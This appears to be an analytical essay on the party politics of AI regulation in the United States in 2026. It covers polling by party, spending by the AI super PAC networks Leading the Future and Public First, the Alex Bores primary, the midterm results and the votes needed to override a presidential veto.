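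In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they felt more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said this, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

During 2026 several measures showed Democrats becoming the more sceptical party.

- In February, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes as a change.
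- Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found no significant party difference in fear of losing one's job to AI until the end of 2025, then a gap of 4.2 points in early 2026.
- In April, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026).
- In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had come to think better of AI over the past year.

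Part of this probably reflects who was president. A Democrat who doubts that the government can regulate AI may simply be doubting Trump.

Polls differ on how far apart the parties are over the pace of AI. In a poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). In a poll by AP and the research centre NORC published in October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two polls used different samples and wording, so comparing them can't show whether Republicans' views changed after Trump's posts in September.

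### Data centres, consumer harms and catastrophic risk

The table below compares voters on these three issues. The first four rows come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. The last two come from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). They compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump.

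| Opinion | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Expect AI to harm children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Expect AI to harm privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
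| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | 14 |

With samples of this size, a party gap can easily be off by about seven points, so the order of the smaller gaps is uncertain. The largest gap is on regulation, which agrees with the studies of state and local officials. People in both parties see similar dangers but differ more on whether the government should act.

So far, voters are not sorting by party over data centres. Between the spring and summer surveys, which had mostly the same respondents, opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Their reasons may differ, since 58% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. Politicians are further apart. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on building data centres, while Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, told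 NOTUS that many in his party were focused on how to build the power plants and data centres that AI needs.

Members of Congress have agreed most on consumer harms, especially those involving children or sexual images. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House by 409 to 2. But racial discrimination by algorithms, also a consumer harm, divided state legislators before any other issue did.

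In the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But Trump voters were more likely to oppose a pause, at 40% compared with 28% of Harris voters. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's explanation that many people, particularly Trump's voters, also want to stay ahead of China. Republican politicians constantly give this reason, so voters may have learned it from them, or the politicians may be repeating what their voters already believed.

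The difference between the issues matters when legislators write a bill. *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, in Hindustan Times, reports an argument by Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that supports AI regulation. He argues that supporters of regulation may have to compromise over whether a federal bill covers only existential risks or also chatbots and companies' legal liability. A broad bill might attract Republicans who care about children but have never considered the risk of extinction. It would also give opponents more to object to, as Biden's order did.

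### An experiment with candidates

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes how voters of each party see him. The study surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra samples in six states. Each person read about one candidate, whose party and position the researchers chose at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

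Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who would hold companies liable. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about limiting the states, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly against it. The researchers also showed people statements by well-known figures without saying who had made them. Only 35% agreed with Sacks that America should clear away red tape to help its AI companies win, and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against the working man.

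Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that had campaigned against pre-emption. They accept that people are poor judges of how they will vote. None of the three positions concerned catastrophic risk. The experiment also did not test how Republicans respond to an AI law when told that Democratic leaders support it. Merkley and Stecula ran that kind of test on climate science, and Republicans became more sceptical. Because the statements were anonymous, the responses suggest what people think of an argument without a party cue, and some Republicans may well have liked Sacks's statement more with his name, or Trump's, attached.

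By mid-September, Republican voters had not simply adopted Trump's view of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were not sure. When asked to choose between safety and innovation, 73% of Republicans put safety first, compared with 80% of Democrats.

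These opinions may not be very firm. In June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. People who seldom think about a subject are the most likely to accept their party's view of it.

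## The 2026 elections and the dispute over party strategy in AI safety

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation had together spent more than $70 million on the candidates, and the largest network on each side had set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. After the election, the AI safety movement had many more allies among Democrats than among Republicans, but a Republican president could still veto those allies' bills.

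### Two networks with a committee for each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. It advocates light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state rules. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2024 spent heavily against candidates the industry disliked and rewarded its allies in both parties. Fairshake's former spokesman Josh Vlasto, once a Democratic aide, runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Its committee for Democrats is Think Big, and its committee for Republicans is American Mission.

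Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First some months later to oppose it. They want binding safety rules for the leading AI companies and support state AI laws. They back Democratic candidates through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republican candidates through Defending Our Values. A Republican can therefore accept help from a committee that has never supported a Democrat, although largely the same donors fund both committees.

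The main donor is Anthropic, which gave $40 million in 2026 to the network's nonprofit arm, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But a gift that pays for a nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns frees other donors' money for candidates, so the condition matters less than it may seem to. The nonprofit does not have to name those donors.

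Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political money, broke down both networks' spending by party in early July, after most of the important primaries.

| Spending to early July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | None |
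| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.1 million |

In this table, Public First had spent more on Democrats than on Republicans, but its total for Democrats includes roughly $13 million spent on one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Excluding Bores, the group had spent about twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

Both networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. The Los Angeles Times reported that one of Public First's committees spent more than $950,000 to help Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in her primary, and that an advertisement for her quoted President Trump's praise. Maloy had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, which gave Public First a reason to support her, but her opponent suspected that the group really backed her because of Stewart, who held the seat before her.

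### Groups that wanted to make AI money toxic

Two newer groups also wanted stricter rules but worked mainly against candidates. Guardrails Alliance takes money from employees of AI companies and from two unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups in AI politics, that both groups see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself. They want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it, and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

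Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates in the general election, all Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed four Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Think Big had endorsed. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so nine of their ten combined targets were Republicans.

Public First needs Republicans to believe that they can support AI regulation and still win their primaries. A Republican who sees nine of his colleagues attacked in the name of AI safety may conclude that it is a Democratic cause, and he is unlikely to check which committee paid for each advertisement.

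### The Alex Bores primary

Bores, a computer engineer and New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target. He was then well behind the leaders in a crowded Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Weigel thought the attack helped Bores by making him better known.

Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores. Its advertisements mostly portrayed him as untrustworthy rather than criticizing the RAISE Act. They linked him to effective altruism's worst scandal by pointing out that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to support him in 2022. Public First ran advertisements about the law, saying that Bores had put real safeguards on AI. A third committee, Dream NYC, spent at least $1.7 million for him. Its two largest donors were safety-minded employees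 of Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the legislator who wrote a law it opposed, and other legislators may have taken note. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the district's Democrats did not reject the policy. Bores also lost despite having the better-funded side behind him, as Public First spent well over 50% more than Leading the Future.

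Leading the Future lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### Why the spending totals disagree

After the election, reporters published very different figures for what the AI groups had spent.

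| Amount | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's midterm spending | The group's own figures |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Tracker by the writer Molly White |
| $72.3 million | All AI super PACs, to 6 November | Transformer's tracker, reported by Gage |
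| $50.7 million | Both large networks, primaries only | Sledge's analysis of federal records |

The first two figures add up to at least $117 million, about $40 million more than either tracker found for all AI super PACs combined. The trackers count independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission, which are sums that outside groups spend urging people to vote for or against federal candidates. A network's own total can also include staff, polling, issue advertisements by its nonprofit and money it passes to other committees. Public First, for example, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Democrat running for the House in California. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which is outside the federal system.

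Published totals also depend on when they were compiled and which committees they count. In the South Carolina Senate race, the totals for the industry's support of the Republican, Darline Graham, are $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million. The highest includes spending by Building the Future, a new committee linked to Leading the Future that joined the race in its last weeks. The committees' final reports were not due until 3 December.

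The amounts that groups said they had raised are even less reliable as a guide to spending. In April, Leading the Future announced a total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Its main committee had reported $50.3 million for 2025 and $25 million for the first quarter of 2026, together about half that amount. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed, so some of it was probably pledged but not yet received, and Brockman broke at least one pledge.

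Federal records are the better source for comparing the two sides' election campaigns because both sides report under the same rules. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, counted $27.9 million in spending by the industry's committees and $44.4 million by the various groups that wanted stricter rules. By this count, the advocates of regulation outspent the industry, whose campaign funds they had complained about for a year.

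### The November results

The Democrats won at least 259 House seats, a gain of 45, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won. The winning Democrats included Wiener, who had sponsored the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on AI law in Colorado. Most of the Republicans it supported lost. Gage names four who lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and one who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was running against an independent.

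Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but it had put much of its money into safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how little such a record means. Fairshake won all 74 of the races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general elections, and all three lost. Graham's defeat by Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", was the most surprising, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024.

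All the targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The wins and losses support him less than he suggests. Voters were angry about prices, the war with Iran and corruption (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*). A president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. In a wave like this, a group that opposes nine Republicans and one Democrat will do very well even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Gage makes the same point about the two groups' perfect record.

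A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the position of the AI group supporting the candidate. The Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in close races lost, as did most of those whom the opposing network, Public First, supported. Democrats won with either network's help. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed in his primary, beat Republican Scott Singer, whom Public First backed.

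Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing the Republicans Public First backed with similar Republicans who had no help from either network. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it might be inconclusive with so few candidates.

Local referendums on data centres are better evidence, since no candidate's party appeared on the ballot. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, by Gage's count. The Cato Institute cautions that about half of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. Places where residents had already organised against a data centre were also more likely to hold a vote. Even so, 40 out of 41 is hard to explain without hostility among Republicans as well as Democrats. But these votes are evidence of opinion on data centres, and a voter worried about her electricity bill may never have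 thought about humans losing control of AI.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. The figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans.

Other polls seem to contradict this. In October fewer than 1% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, just above climate change. The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet, used similar figures to argue that the Democrats had not won by running against technology. It also cited a comparison by Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, in which Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support banning data centres. That difference may only reflect which candidates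 ran in which states.

The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues "major" but can choose only one as the most important. AI was probably one more reason for many people to vote as they already intended.

The 26-point gap between the parties is harder to interpret. It is wider than the gaps on AI's dangers in the summer and September polls. But the question combined AI with data centres and did not ask which way the issue had influenced people's votes, so a Republican who wanted more data centres could also have answered "major". Democrats may also have been more likely to call anything associated with Trump important. The poll shows that fewer Republicans than Democrats said the issue affected their vote, but it cannot show that Republicans had stopped worrying about AI.

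### Congress after the election

On 4 November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, said that her party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. New members had more modest plans. Rutinel wanted companies to report serious safety incidents and submit to independent reviews before releasing major models. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposed a technical agency like the Food and Drug Administration.

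Trump answered that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". The Democrats also planned to pursue other priorities in their first hundred days, including early votes on Medicaid and health insurance.

A few Republicans moved the other way. On 11 November Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centres, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). Bernie Sanders had already proposed one. Republican activists were also pressing the party to distance itself from Elon Musk and other technology executives, according to *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, an Arabic article by Miller and Morris on the backlash against Silicon Valley. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump organiser, complained that Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their own voters.

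The industry was also adjusting. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, and Palantir and Meta hired lobbyists with Democratic connections. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million and promised to spend again in 2028.

### The votes needed to override a veto

Democrats can pass an AI bill in the House without Republican votes. They need 218 votes if everyone is present, so 41 of their 259 members could vote against it. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, they would need four Republicans.

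If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators with full attendance. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reported that three House seats were still open on 2 December. A recount had begun in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two Louisiana districts were to hold runoffs on 12 December.

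| If every Democrat votes to override | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic votes | 259 to 262 | 56 |
| Votes needed | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed | 28 to 31 | 11 |
| Share of the chamber's Republicans | 16% to 18% | 25% |

For each Democrat who votes no, the bill needs one more Republican vote. If 20 House Democrats and three Senate Democrats voted no, it would need up to 51 Republican representatives and 14 Republican senators.

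Winning over a quarter of Republican senators is possible. In 1969, a third of those who voted on Nixon's Safeguard programme opposed it, although only about an eighth supported McCain's climate bill in 2003. But overriding a veto is harder than passing a bill, because each member must openly defy a president who has just rejected it. In March 2019, 12 Republican senators voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and only 14 House Republicans voted to override him, half the minimum now needed to override a veto of an AI law. Congress overrode only one of his first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill, when he had less than three weeks left in office.

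Trump might not veto a narrow bill. He accepted some testing of advanced models in 2026 as a national security measure, and he would find it awkward to reject similar tests in a bill that also funded the armed forces. The main obstacle would then be getting 60 votes in the Senate.

### Keeping allies in both parties

Public First's founders think that both parties must take responsibility for the risks of AI. The vote count in Congress supports their view, because until January 2029 no federal AI law can pass over Trump's veto without the votes of dozens of Republicans. The research on repeals suggests that those votes would also make a law less likely to be repealed later.

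Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, gave similar advice after the election. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," he said, urging supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He was right about the votes, but his side has less to lose if no coalition forms. A bill has to pass both chambers, so its opponents need to stop it only once, and any reluctant senator whose vote is essential can ask for a weaker text.

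The bigger problem is finding Republican allies, and several candidates who might have helped lost in the election. Mike Rogers, who had said in September that AI development must slow down, lost the Michigan Senate race to El-Sayed. Alliance for a Better Future supported him, as well as Susan Collins of Maine and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, who also lost. Observers of AI politics disagree about that group. Gage calls it pro-AI and allied with the industry, while Miller and Morris describe it as a conservative group in favour of regulation.

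The Republicans who survived a wave of this size mostly hold safe seats, where a primary opponent is a bigger threat than a Democrat. Public First's gift to Maloy may therefore be a better model than its support for Republicans in close general elections. A Republican who supports safety tests needs help when Trump's allies call her disloyal, which will usually happen in a primary. Helping in primaries would be slow and expensive, and it might require Public First to back people whom many of its Democratic supporters dislike.

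### Working while few voters are watching

Some people in the AI safety movement think AI will become a partisan issue as soon as enough voters care about it, whatever the movement does. They think the parties' need to disagree about anything important matters more than which candidates donors support. They conclude that the movement should try to keep its bills out of the news and pass them early. The two parties in Congress often agree on subjects that get little coverage, when neither party's leaders have made the vote a test of loyalty.

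The history of AI law gives this some support. Idaho's Republican legislature unanimously passed the state's law on pre-trial software before most voters had heard of such software. The research on climate opinion also supports it, since Republicans became more sceptical of climate science after hearing prominent Democrats endorse it.

By November 2026 it was late for AI safety advocates to try to avoid public attention. More than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a major factor, and the president had called the alarm a hoax. But few voters ranked AI among their most important issues, and those who did may have been thinking mainly of data centres. A technical bill on reporting security failures could still attract little notice. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, told MeriTalk that he wanted both parties to work on practical measures to strengthen cyber defences.

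Keeping quiet is also risky, because politicians who feel no pressure from voters listen more to lobbyists. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared the industry's spending. If he is right, public anger is the movement's main protection against groups like Leading the Future, and the movement would lose it by keeping quiet. A bill without opponents can also fail because nobody pushes for it, and the Senate's bipartisan AI plan of 2024 led to little.

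### Relying on the Democrats

Ansari and Casar want AI to be a Democratic priority, and some supporters of AI safety are comfortable with that. These supporters point out that parties have produced many important policies without the other party's agreement, and that a cause may do better with one committed party than with two that ignore it.

From January 2027, Democrats will control the committees in both chambers and can hold hearings, demand documents and question executives under oath without any Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology companies would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. An investigation might uncover facts about dangerous models that companies would not disclose under a voluntary accord. Democratic states can also pass their own laws, as California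 and New York did, unless a federal law pre-empts them.

The Democrats cannot pass a strict federal law soon, even with their large majorities. They could perhaps pass one in 2029 if they won the presidency and kept Congress. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly might think this worth waiting for, but many people in the movement worry about systems that companies could build before then.

The Democrats are also less united than their campaign speeches suggested. By September, Think Big had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries, mostly to support candidates, and had endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Such help does not guarantee loyalty, since Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, still called for federal guardrails, and some of the Republicans it had helped called for state ones. But a movement that could turn only to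 the Democrats would be competing with wealthy donors for the party's attention, and its members' votes could not offset the donors' money. It would be close to capture. Like the Council for a Livable World, it could still choose between Democrats in primaries, though the Bores race showed how expensive that has become.

### Joining the opposition to AI companies

Guardrails Alliance says it wants "to make AI money politically toxic". Its approach appeals to people who care about jobs, electricity bills and the power of billionaires. These people far outnumber those who worry about losing control of AI, and they belong to both parties. Hawley and Sanders now agree on a data-centre moratorium, and the voters who approved restrictions in Ohio must have included non-Democrats. Opposition to data centres may be the only mass movement available to people who want to slow AI development.

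But the two causes have different aims. Blocking a data centre in one county does not get any model tested for dangerous abilities, and the company can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute, which favours local decisions on data centres but opposes a national ban, noted that Google had announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid and would probably slow the industry, but a company could still train a dangerous model with the computers it already had. Congress might also drop the moratorium in exchange for cheaper electricity, which would satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters but give the safety movement nothing.

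Scientists would also become associated with claims outside their expertise. An AI researcher has some authority when she explains how a model might deceive its testers, but she has no special knowledge of water supplies or how a data centre affects household bills. If her allies exaggerate these harms, opponents will blame her. The Union of Concerned Scientists had similar trouble when it called SDI economically ruinous and morally repugnant.

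The alliance is also awkward for populists because Public First depends on Anthropic's money, and a campaign against AI companies' money in politics applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI's president. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants to reduce money in politics, told The New Republic that he would prefer none of these super PACs to exist, but that as long as they do, he would rather have some of the money on the side of regulation. Other populists may be less forgiving, and a Democrat who wins with Public First's help could have Guardrails Alliance's argument used against him in his next primary.

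Carson sounded more like a populist after the election. He told Miller and Morris that voters had rejected the technology executives who had courted Trump, and that the results proved there was a real American opposition to the whole AI project. He could easily say that to Democrats, but his co-founder would have to put it differently to the Republican senators whose votes they still needed.
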